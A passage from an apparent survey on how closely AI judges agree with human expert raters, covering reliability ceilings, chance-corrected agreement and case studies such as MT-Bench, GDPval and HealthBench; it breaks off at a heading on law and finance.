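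When single ratings are very noisy, the size of the panel matters even more. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tests a model that estimates how safe streets look to people. A single rating of an image had a reliability of about 0.14, which puts the ceiling on the model's correlation at 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. With the ratings the researchers collected, the ceiling was 0.737 and the model's correlation was 0.262. Dividing 0.262 by 0.737 gives 0.36, an estimate of the model's correlation with error-free ratings. The model is therefore weak even after allowing for noise in the ratings.

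When raters agree closely, noise in their ratings explains almost none of a judge's shortfall. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. Their averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.996, so the highest agreement a judge could reach was almost exactly 1, and any substantial shortfall came from the judges.

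These formulas describe Pearson's correlation, but *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) extends them to kappa with quadratic weights, the usual statistic in automated essay scoring. The same ceilings hold approximately if the scorer's average and spread match those of the human scores. Uto tested this by simulating 1,000 essays with known true scores from 0 to 10 and two raters who made random errors. With large errors, the raters had a weighted kappa of 0.48 with each other. For agreement with the raters' average, the formulas gave 0.56 for a human-like scorer and 0.81 for a perfect one. Directly comparing the true scores with that average gave 0.80. The gaps were much narrower with smaller errors, where the raters had a weighted kappa of 0.90 with each other and the formulas gave 0.92 for a human-like scorer and 0.97 for a perfect one.

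The formula for how well one rater correlates with the average of many also fits real data. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used recordings of English learners that about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. The formula predicted a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the consensus, and the measured value was 0.62. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.39. Uehara's automated scorer, which combines measurements of speech timing with an AI model's rating, reached 0.82 against the consensus. That is far above a typical rater, but a perfect scorer could have reached 0.99 because the panel was so large.

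The "ceiling" in Uehara's title and the "upper bound" of Bavaresco and colleagues refer to the level of agreement one rater reaches. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both that level and the limit for an ideal model, and calls each a ceiling.

### Estimating the ceiling from real ratings

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and that raters are equally noisy on every item. Real datasets often break both assumptions. *RHO-PERFECT* (Cumlin, 2026) proposes an estimate called ρ-Perfect that allows the number of ratings and the amount of disagreement among raters to vary from item to item.

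Cumlin defines a perfect predictor as one that gives each item's expected average rating. The averages that researchers actually record vary more than these expected averages, because they also contain rating noise. The correlation between the two works out as

ρ-Perfect = √(variance of expected averages / variance of recorded averages)

The expected averages can't be observed, but their variance equals the variance of the recorded averages minus the noise. To estimate the noise, Cumlin divides the variance of the ratings within each item by that item's number of ratings, then averages the results across items. Suppose each item has three ratings, the recorded averages have a variance of 1, and the ratings within each item have a variance of 0.75. The noise is then 0.75 / 3 = 0.25, so the expected averages have a variance of 0.75. ρ-Perfect is √0.75, or about 0.87, the same as in the worked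 case with three experts. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

If the estimate is right, its square should equal the correlation between two separate panels that rate the same items. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that people had rated twice, and so randomly divided the raters in four existing datasets into two panels, predicted the correlation from the first panel alone, and then measured it.

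| Dataset | Predicted correlation | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality) | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP (emotional response to music) | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The predictions are close except on SOMOS, where the gap disappeared when Cumlin split each item's ratings instead of the raters. An intraclass correlation was much less accurate on MovieLens, where films have from 5 to 583 ratings. It gave a reliability of 0.90, but the two panels correlated at only 0.73.

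The estimate can help show whether a low score comes from the model or from noisy ratings. Cumlin applied it to DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. Over all the recordings, the model's correlation was 0.873 and the estimated ceiling was 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392 and the ceiling to 0.701. Noisier ratings explain part of the fall, but the model's correlation also fell from 92% of the ceiling to 56%.

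Pieper and Voran (2026) independently derived essentially the same formula in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*. They applied it to 18 tests of speech, image and video quality and found ceilings from 0.86 to 0.99. The lowest was for a test with about 3.5 ratings per recording. They point out that the ceiling is an expected value, so a model can occasionally exceed it by luck but not consistently. The ceiling also doesn't apply to data the model was trained on, because the model may have learned the noise in those ratings.

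The ceiling can be very uncertain. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges on work from several hundred occupations, split the human raters into random halves and compared the halves' average scores for each occupation. The correlation was 0.049. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this gives a reliability of 0.093 for the full group and a ceiling of about 0.30. The interval around the correlation ran from 0.010 to 0.087, which corresponds to ceilings from 0.14 to 0.40. The ceiling also depends heavily on the level of averaging. For families of occupations, the reliability was 0.731, which would give a ceiling of about 0.85.

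### The dispute over the upper limit

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) looked for the origin of the claim that human agreement limits machine performance. They and a professional search service found six papers that made the claim, some by prominent researchers, but none of the six cited a source for it.

They then looked for counterexamples. The search service collected about 100 papers that reported both human agreement and a system's performance, and kept those in which the system scored higher than the human agreement. Six papers remained, covering 20 systems, and four of the papers were biomedical. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting heart attacks from health records. Across the 20 systems, median human agreement was 0.75 and median system performance was 0.836.

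Boguslav and Cohen's argument that these results are not just noise is weak. It rests on a strong correlation, 0.81, between performance and human agreement across the 20 systems. But they had selected systems that scored above human agreement, and no system can score above 1, so high agreement guaranteed high performance. Many of the comparisons also compared a system's F1 score with the annotators' kappa. The two statistics are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark phrases in a long text, but chance agreement is higher in yes-or-no tasks such as detecting deception, the subject of one of the six papers.

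*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoided these problems by simulating the annotators and using the same statistic for people and machine. Each simulated item had a number, and a higher number made an annotator more likely to give the item a positive label. Two annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model learned from the training labels and predicted the test labels.

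Over 100 runs of the simulation, the annotators had an average F1 of 0.58 with each other, and the model had 0.67 with the annotators. Kappa was 0.16 among the annotators and more than twice that, about 0.35, between the model and the annotators. The labels in this simulation are so random that no predictor could expect a kappa much above 0.35, so the model was already close to the highest agreement it could expect to reach.

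In a second set of simulations, the researchers made the task harder for the model. They varied how consistent the annotators were, how far their standards differed, how much information the annotators had that the model lacked, and whether the model's predictions were noisy. The model beat inter-annotator agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the model lacked some of the annotators' information, and in seven its predictions were also noisy. Larger differences between the annotators' standards increased the model's advantage, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

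This one counterexample is enough to refute a strict limit, but it doesn't show how often real AI judges exceed inter-expert agreement. The simulated model had learned from the same two annotators who tested it, whereas an AI judge may have only written instructions and may apply a standard that none of the experts share. Richie and colleagues also found that models performed better when annotators agreed more, which may be why so many people believe in the limit.

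*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a classifier that does better than a realistic model of a human may have learned noise in the dataset rather than become more accurate. This warning applies most clearly to scores above the ceiling. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are correct and notes that a score much above this would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. A score between inter-expert agreement and the ceiling may reflect either greater accuracy or a mistake that the judge shares with the experts.

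### When the formulas fail

Experts who trained together or follow the same outdated guideline can make the same mistake. Suppose they all mislabel the same 10% of answers, and on the other 90% each is right five times out of six, with independent mistakes. Two experts still match on 75% of answers, so their match rate does not reveal the shared error. The simple model would again put the ceiling for a perfect judge at 85%. However, a judge that is always right would match an expert on only 75% of answers, while a judge that repeats the shared mistake but is otherwise perfect would match on 85%.

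| Judge | True accuracy | Match with one expert | Match with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 75% | 83% |
| Repeats the experts' shared mistake | 90% | 85% | 93% |

Adding experts to the panel doesn't help, because the less accurate judge's match rate approaches 100% while the more accurate judge's approaches only 90%. As *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains, majority votes become more reliable with more voters only if mistakes behave like random noise. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves that, when researchers score judges by their match rate with the annotators, the best possible judge is one that predicts the majority vote, even where the majority is wrong.

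According to Xu and colleagues, a judge's match rate with pooled labels can be treated as a minimum estimate of its accuracy, provided that whenever the pooled label is wrong, the judge is at least as likely to give the right label as to repeat the error. The second judge in the table doesn't meet this condition, and its 93% match rate overstates its 90% accuracy. Checking the condition requires evidence of the right answer that doesn't come from the same experts, such as a patient's later diagnosis.

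Split-panel tests such as Cumlin's can't detect shared mistakes either, because both halves of the panel make them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gives an example from SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary on four criteria. Both panels' average ratings were reliable, at about 0.79 for the experts on coherence and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so the formulas give ceilings of 0.89 and 0.91. Yet the two panels' averages barely correlated with each other, at 0.01 to 0.07 depending on the criterion. An AI judge correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The panels were evidently measuring different things, and their reliability doesn't show which, if either, was measuring summary quality.

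The SummEval experts' errors may not have been independent, because they rated in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores during the second. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. Discussing the scores may have helped the experts correct real mistakes, or they may simply have moved towards one another, and either would raise the calculated ceiling on a judge's agreement with them.

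Some answers have no single right label, which lowers the maximum agreement a judge can reach with an expert. Suppose half of the answers are clear and every expert labels them correctly, while the other half are ambiguous and each expert is equally likely to choose either label. Two experts will agree on all of the clear answers and half of the ambiguous ones, or 75% of the total. A judge can also agree with any one expert on at most 75% of the answers, because whichever label it gives an ambiguous answer, the expert has a 50% chance of choosing the other label. In this case, the judge's maximum agreement with an expert equals the agreement between experts.

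If two experts agree on 75% of answers, the highest agreement a judge can reach with an expert is between 75% and 85%, depending on how far disagreement is concentrated in particular answers. It is 85% if all answers are equally hard, and 75% if half are clear and half are ambiguous. Adding a third expert can't distinguish these cases, because three experts would be unanimous on 62.5% of answers in both. Adding a fourth can, because four experts would split two against two on about 9% of answers in the first case and about 19% in the second.

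Experts may also hold firm but opposing views, like the psychiatrists who disagreed about whether a chatbot must state outright that it is an AI. The formulas treat such differences as noise around a true score, which is just the average opinion. A judge could therefore reach the ceiling by giving middling scores that no expert would defend. In 2021, Hashimoto, Bernstein and their co-authors proposed disagreement deconvolution, which uses each rater's self-consistency to separate stable opinions from noise. If two experts each give the same labels when they see the same answers again, but still disagree with each other, more careful labelling will not make them agree. The developer then has to decide whose standard the judge should follow.

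## Studies in which experts choose between two answers

The best-known claim about AI judges, that they agree with people more than 80% of the time, comes from a 2023 study in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. In later studies of the same kind, AI judges agreed less often with dietitians, psychologists and other professionals. The professionals also disagreed with one another, in one study almost as often as if they had chosen at random.

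### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered them, ranging from LLaMA-13B, a small model with no chat training, to GPT-4. Human raters and GPT-4, acting as the AI judge, compared two answers at a time and chose the better one or called a tie.

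The 58 raters were mostly graduate students. The paper counts them as experts because they are more skilled than average crowdworkers. But each rated at least 20 random questions rather than questions from their own field, so on most questions they were closer to well-educated lay raters than to experts.

| | Judge and one rater | Two raters | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
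| First question, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-up, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Follow-up, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |

On either measure, GPT-4 agreed with a rater about as often as two raters agreed with each other. The "over 80%" figure excludes ties, and with them about a third of the comparisons. The published counts for the first question imply that, on the excluded comparisons, GPT-4 and a rater agreed only about 32% of the time, and two raters about 27%.

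Leaving out ties also hides a judge's inconsistency. Zheng and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. Without ties, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, both matched the raters on 85% of first questions. With ties included, Claude-v1 matched them on 54% and GPT-4 on 66%. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders 24% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 65% of the time.

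The match rate also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with raters about 70% of the time when the two models being compared were of similar quality, and almost 100% of the time when one was far better. An average that includes pairs such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B is a poor guide to how well a judge would compare two good models.

The match rate between two raters can be lower than the rate a judge could reach, so Zheng and colleagues also measured how often a rater matched the majority vote. This was 81% with ties and 90% without, and they called it the upper bound for the judge.

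This bound adds almost no information to the original match rates, because the majority includes the rater's own vote. When two raters split, each gets half credit for matching the "majority", so the bound is halfway between their match rate and 100%. A match rate of 63% gives a bound of 81.5%, and 81% gives 90.5%. The same is true for three raters choosing between two labels, and judging by the published counts, most comparisons with several votes probably had only two or three. A judge could reach the bound only by predicting the raters' accidental choices as well as their considered ones.

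Some choices were probably accidental. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their own vote. They may have noticed something they had missed, or GPT-4 may simply have been persuasive.

The paper's abstract describes GPT-4 as "achieving over 80% agreement, the same level of agreement between humans", without mentioning the ties or the graduate students. The conclusion treats this agreement as the foundation for evaluating chatbots with AI judges. Researchers have since applied the figures to different tasks. *MindTailor* (2026) tests a system that gives people emotional support, and uses MT-Bench's 63% and 81% as the human reference point for its own judges. Its three judge models agreed with one another on 66% to 76% of comparisons when ties were counted and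 82% to 91% when they were excluded, all above the human figures. But MT-Bench had no questions about emotional support, and its raters' disagreements about coding and travel writing don't show how often counsellors would disagree about comforting someone. Agreement between two models can also come from a shared bias.

### Dietitians and psychologists

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI judge would do as well on questions that require professional knowledge. Ten dietitians and ten psychologists compared AI answers to 25 prompts in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same answers twice, once with general instructions and once with instructions to judge as a specialist in the field would (an "expert persona").

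| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge with expert persona and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

With general instructions, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 11 or 12 percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. With an expert persona, the gap was 7 or 8 points. In a follow-up, GPT-4 agreed more often with lay raters, matching them on 80% of prompts with general instructions and 76% with the persona. These results suggest that GPT-4 preferred answers that appeal to lay people, and that the persona moved its preferences slightly towards those of the experts.

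However, these differences may amount to very few prompts. With 25 prompts, each one is worth four percentage points, and every figure for the judge is a multiple of four. Switching from general instructions to the persona would have raised the judge's matches with the dietitians from 16 prompts to 17, and with the psychologists from 15 to 16.

The same arithmetic suggests that Szymanski and colleagues compared the judge with a pooled label, such as the majority's choice on each prompt. If the judge's six percentages were averages over many individual votes, the chance of all six being multiples of four would be only about 1 in 4,000. The dietitians' 75% is not a multiple of four, which fits an average over pairs of experts. However, the paper does not state how it combined the votes, and it reports a p-value below 0.0001, which counts against this inference because it would take hundreds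 of separate votes.

If the judge was compared with the experts' pooled label, while the experts were compared with one another individually, the comparison favoured the judge. If mistakes are independent, a judge as accurate as a single dietitian would match the majority of a large panel about 85% of the time. The judge's 64% would then be about 21 points short, rather than 11.

Sampling error is a bigger problem. If the judge matched 16 of 25 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 80%, which includes both the 50% expected by chance and the dietitians' agreement with one another. The intervals for the other three comparisons with experts are just as wide, so the study can't establish the size of the gap, or even that a gap exists in either field alone. The difference between lay raters and experts is also uncertain because it amounts to only three to five prompts. It would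 be easier to interpret alongside the lay raters' agreement with one another.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current judge might agree with the same professionals more often. A researcher would still need more than 300 independent comparisons to estimate a match rate near 70% to within five points either way.

### OpenAI's grader for professional work

GDPval used far more material. Its public set has 220 tasks, and experts from the relevant occupation compared each model's work with a human professional's. For the main results, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each result. The automated grader, based on GPT-5, made the same comparisons.

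An expert's verdict, H, is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The grader's verdict, A, uses the same scale. Agreement on one piece of work is then

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

OpenAI scores agreement between the grader and an expert as 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they give opposite verdicts and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. Because of the half credit, its agreement figures are not strict match rates. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts. The comparison is matched because both figures use individual experts' verdicts, the same formula and the same tasks.

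The average leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often could not grade them or was unlikely to grade them reliably. Some required internet access, and three software tasks required programming languages that the grader could not run. The grader also had trouble with certain fonts and with sounds other than speech. If these tasks were included and the grader agreed with experts on them only at the level of chance, its score would fall by less than one point, so leaving them out doesn't explain the result. The omission matters more to a developer whose tasks involve music or software.

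A more serious weakness is that the grader agreed less well with experts when it assessed work by OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own responses. The difficulty of telling strong models' work from a professional's can't fully explain the pattern, because the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer in the test. The grader is therefore least dependable for comparing OpenAI's models with their competitors.

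### What remains after correcting for chance

OpenAI describes the grader as only five points below the experts (65.7 against 70.8). A grader that picked verdicts at random would score well above zero, so dividing one score by the other, which gives 93%, makes the grader look closer to the experts than it is.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct for chance. They argue that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less directly applicable because the graders give ordered scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. This is true of the basic versions of kappa, but weighted kappa and the ordinal and interval versions of alpha are meant for ordered scores. OpenAI's formula, 1 − |H − A|, is the observed agreement in a weighted kappa with linear weights on a three-point scale. Calculating that kappa would require only one more quantity, the agreement expected by chance.

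In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also applied alpha to this kind of verdict. They had computer scientists choose between AI-written research proposals, counted a tie as half a vote for each proposal, and reported alpha for all five of their criteria.

To estimate chance agreement for GDPval, suppose all three scores are equally common. Two random verdicts then form one of nine equally likely combinations. Three are identical and earn 1, four are half a point apart and earn 0.5, and two are opposite and earn 0. The average is

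(3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 9 = 55.6%

The grader's weighted kappa is (0.657 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556), or 0.23. For two experts it is (0.708 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556), or 0.34. The grader's kappa is about two thirds of the experts', while its raw agreement is 93% of theirs. The raw scores differ by five points, and the ratio falls because kappa subtracts the 0.556 expected from random verdicts, which is most of both scores.

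The three scores were probably not equally common. Patwardhan and colleagues report that GPT-4o beat the human professional in 12.5% of comparisons, o4-mini in 29.1%, o3 in 35.2% and GPT-5 in 39.0%, an average of 29%. The next table shows how the result changes with the mix of scores, assuming the grader and the experts use the scores in the same proportions.

| Mix of scores | Chance agreement | Grader and expert, weighted kappa | Two experts, weighted kappa | Grader's share of the experts' figure |
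|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half wins, half losses | 50.0% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 75% |
| Equal wins, ties and losses | 55.6% | 0.23 | 0.34 | 67% |
| 29% wins, 71% losses | 58.9% | 0.17 | 0.29 | 57% |

The grader falls well short of the experts in every row. The exact share is uncertain, but OpenAI could calculate it from the verdicts it already has.

The win rates also show that 66% agreement may require little skill. A grader that always preferred the human's work, without opening the files, would agree with an expert on 71% of comparisons involving these four models if there were no ties, and on 66% if ties made up another 10% of verdicts. OpenAI's grader scored 65.7%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's average also covers other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Still, the agreement figure alone doesn't rule out the possibility that the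 grader has learned little more than that professionals usually win.

Chance also helps explain why both the grader and the experts agreed most on the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues plausibly attribute this to weaker work being easier to distinguish from a professional's. But when a model wins only 12.5% of the time and there are no ties, random verdicts in the same proportions would agree 78% of the time, compared with 52% for a model that wins 39% of the time.

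Other experts re-examined a sample of the cases in which experts had preferred the human's work to GPT-5's, and 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading GDPval and does not consider the automated grader a full substitute.

### Judges that agree with experts more than experts agree with each other

Research proposals are harder to compare than most professional work because nobody yet knows which ideas will succeed. In *Ideation Arena*, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons, and 3,888 of the pairs were each judged by at least two of them. Two experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. The best of 14 AI judges, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 72.56% for agreement with the experts.

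The judge's 72.56% and the experts' 56.8% cannot be compared directly because they use different measures. The judge gets half credit when the expert called a tie, and random guessing would score 50.57%. The experts' figure appears to count only identical verdicts, in which case random guessing would score between a third and a half, depending on how common ties are. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that AI judges still cannot reliably reproduce experts' preferences, or the opposite conclusion that the judge is much better than an expert.

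Two calculations support the reading that the experts' 56.8% counts only identical verdicts. If it included half credit, and experts made their mistakes independently, no judge could exceed about 68% agreement with one expert, but Gemini did. Including half credit would also make the experts' alpha of 0.61 impossible. Even if the figure counts only identical verdicts, an alpha that high requires ties to be common and at least five out of six disagreements to be between a tie and a win, rather than between opposite winners. Chen and colleagues would need to score one expert against another with the formula they used for the judges to settle how the judges compare with the experts.

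The judges did worst on the feasibility criterion, where Gemini's score fell to 64.56%. The paper suggests that judges struggle to notice when a plausible idea has weak methods. The experts also agreed least on feasibility, but their agreement was only three points lower than on overall quality (53.8% against 56.8%). Noisier expert labels could therefore explain part of Gemini's eight-point drop, but probably not all of it.

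Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, made a matched comparison on a similar task. They developed a method for generating unusual research ideas, used an automated system to turn some of the ideas into short research reports, and had GPT-5.5 judge which reports were better. To check its judgments, they recruited 50 people online with a graduate degree and either verified expertise in computer science or a specialisation in AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports without knowing which method had produced them, and five people judged each pair.

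The judge agreed with 68% of the experts' individual verdicts, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge chose the same report as the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge follows the experts' consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

The published figures show almost exactly how the experts voted. If every expert had to choose a winner, the five votes on each pair of answers split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which means that 100%, 60% or 40% of the possible pairs of experts agreed. Only two combinations of these splits fit all three results.

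| Pairs split 5–0 | Pairs split 4–1 | Pairs split 3–2 | Highest possible agreement with individual verdicts | One expert's agreement with the majority of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 72% | 51% |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 76% | 67% |

A judge could have agreed with at most 36 or 38 of the 50 verdicts, by siding with the majority on every pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with 34, which is close to that maximum. The last column shows the held-out expert baseline, with half credit when the other four experts split evenly. GPT-5.5's 80% agreement with the majority exceeds this baseline in both cases, which supports the researchers' conclusion for these ten pairs.

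Ten pairs are too few to generalise from. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. The experts' figure is also uncertain. If all 50 people had voted by tossing a coin, they would have reached at least 58% agreement about 9% of the time.

GPT-5.5's result is some evidence that the experts' votes were not random. If the votes had been coin tosses, any judge would have had less than a 1% chance of matching at least 34 of the 50. GPT-5.5 probably picked up on something that also influenced the experts, but the result doesn't show whether that was the quality of the research.

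Suppose the experts can't tell which report contains better science, but each independently picks the longer one 70% of the time. Two experts will both pick the longer report 49% of the time and both pick the shorter one 9% of the time, so they will agree 58% of the time, as in the study. A program that judges only by length and always picks the longer report will agree with an expert 70% of the time, 12 points more often than the experts agree with each other, without assessing the science. The figures would be the same if each expert recognised the better research 70% of the time and the judge always did.

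Length probably has a weaker effect than this in practice. When Chen and colleagues compared proposals from systems of similar strength, experts preferred the longer one in 52.8% to 58.7% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. The AI judges chose the longer one in 50.9% to 62.0% of their decisive verdicts. But experts and judges may share other superficial preferences, such as for confident writing or familiar methods, and any shared preference can raise a judge's agreement with experts above the experts' baseline.

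When experts agree with each other only 58% of the time, a judge can agree with them more often than that by applying the preferences they share more consistently than they do. Such a judge is useful for predicting which report a panel of experts would prefer on average, and GPT-5.5 may do that better than one hired expert. To show that the judge recognises better research, Artiles and colleagues would need evidence that doesn't depend on the experts' impressions, such as whether repeating the experiments gives the reported results.

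## Studies in which experts check answers against written criteria

An expert who chooses between two answers has to decide what matters as well as which answer does better. Written criteria specify much of what matters in advance, so experts have fewer reasons to disagree. For example, two lawyers who only have to check whether a reply mentions the filing deadline don't need to weigh the deadline against clear writing.

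*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tests legal and financial advice against written criteria. For this test, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion had to cover exactly one point, contain everything needed to check it, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer met it.

Specific criteria seem to help AI judges too. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a method for evaluating AI health assistants, the judge's kappa with a panel of six experts was 0.787, compared with 0.431 for a method based on general principles. Clearer questions can make both the experts and the judge more consistent, so the difference alone doesn't show how much the judge improved.

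Some of experts' disagreements about what matters end up in the criteria. *JHealthBench-L* found contradictory criteria in the original HealthBench, which several physicians had written without reconciling them. In one example, a reply gained 7 points and lost 10 for the same advice to stop a medication. The score would be meaningless even if a judge and a physician agreed perfectly that the reply gave this advice.

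A criterion can also be wrong for the user's country. In a case about chest pain, a machine-translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 replies to the Japanese version met it. After the criterion was adapted to Japan, 48 did. A judge that failed all 54 replies on the unadapted criterion would have applied it correctly but penalised good advice.

### Kappa and macro F1 on one scale

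Because one label often dominates when raters check criteria, these studies usually report kappa or macro F1 instead of match rates. With two labels, the two statistics are almost the same measure on different scales. Suppose two raters disagree on a share d of the labels, and s is the average share that they mark as met. Then

F1 on "met" = 1 − d / 2s

F1 on "not met" = 1 − d / 2(1 − s)

macro F1 = 1 − d / 4s(1 − s)

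Scott's pi for the same raters is 1 − d / 2s(1 − s), so

macro F1 = (1 + pi) / 2

Doubling macro F1 and subtracting one gives Scott's pi, a measure of chance-corrected agreement. Cohen's kappa equals pi when both raters are equally lenient and is otherwise slightly higher, so macro F1 can never exceed (1 + kappa) / 2.

### HealthBench

OpenAI checked HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, on 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, 186 physicians gave 60,896 labels on these criteria. In 94.1% of cases, only two physicians gave labels, so there was no majority when they disagreed. OpenAI compared the grader's labels with each physician's separately and reported a macro F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries on medical topics, repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

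The scores that *MeditronFO* reports for Gemma-4-31B and for individual physicians use the same measure, so all three can be compared.

| Compared with a physician's label | Macro F1 | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 | 0.40 |
| Another physician | 0.672 | 0.34 |

Both judges predict a physician's label slightly better than another physician does. The 95% confidence interval for Gemma-4-31B, 0.692 to 0.705, excludes the physicians' score. But Gemma-4-31B, the newer judge, does no better than GPT-4.1, and agreement is low in every row.

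Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's score mostly reflects a limit set by disagreement among the physicians rather than a weakness of the model, but a rough calculation puts that limit above GPT-4.1's score. Given the 22.5% disagreement rate and the 77% of criteria marked as met, a perfect judge would have a macro F1 of about 0.78 if physicians made independent mistakes at the same rate on every case. If 45% of the cases were toss-ups and the rest were clear, a perfect judge would score about 0.75. GPT-4.1's score is between a third and a half of the way from a typical physician's score to a perfect judge's.

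Physicians' macro F1 with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes. Their disagreement rate ranged from 19.2% on hedging, which concerns how replies handle uncertainty, to 30.0% on seeking missing context. Some of the spread in macro F1 may come from differences in the share of criteria marked as met, rather than in how hard the criteria are to judge. Two physicians who disagree on 20% of labels have a macro F1 of 0.80 if each marks half of the criteria as met, but 0.61 if each marks 85% as met. A judge's macro F1 on a theme is therefore comparable only with the physicians' macro F1 on that theme.

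Dropping unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly change these figures. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven such outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

A more serious limitation is that OpenAI's check covers only the consensus criteria, while most HealthBench criteria each apply to a single conversation. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, these specific criteria made up 35,028 of the 41,180 that GPT-4.1 graded, or 85%. Results from *MeditronFO* suggest that a judge may not behave the same way on both kinds. Gemma-4-31B scored the same model 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did on the consensus criteria, but was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific ones. Measuring agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria alone would not have revealed this reversal.

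### Newer judges on the Japanese version

Newer judges scored higher on *JHealthBench-L*, but they were compared with a label that a review settled after two physicians had graded each reply separately. Nine judge configurations had macro F1 scores from 0.795, for GPT-6.1-Sol, to 0.851, for Qwen3.8-27B. All nine scores were higher than the two physicians' macro F1 against each other, which was 0.756.

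Whether the judges are more accurate than a physician depends on how well the review resolved the physicians' disagreements. The kappa between physicians was 0.51. If the review always led to the right label, a judge as accurate as one physician would have a kappa of about √0.51, or 0.71, and a macro F1 of 0.86. If the review resolved every disagreement at random, the same judge would have a macro F1 of about 0.756. Qwen's macro F1 of 0.851 could therefore mean that it is about as accurate as one physician or clearly more accurate. GPT-6.1-Sol could be more or less accurate than a physician.

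The result also changes when the criteria are added up into a score for the whole reply, which is what a benchmark reports. The two physicians' totals differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. GPT-6.1-Sol's totals differed from the settled ones by 0.261, and Qwen's by 0.144. GPT-6.1-Sol looks worse than the physicians on whole replies, although it looks better on single criteria. This may be because a judge's mistakes add up when they mostly go in one direction, instead of partly cancelling out.

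Some of an AI judge's disagreement with physicians comes from the judge's own inconsistency. When Qwen graded the same replies twice on 183 unchanged criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

### Law and finance

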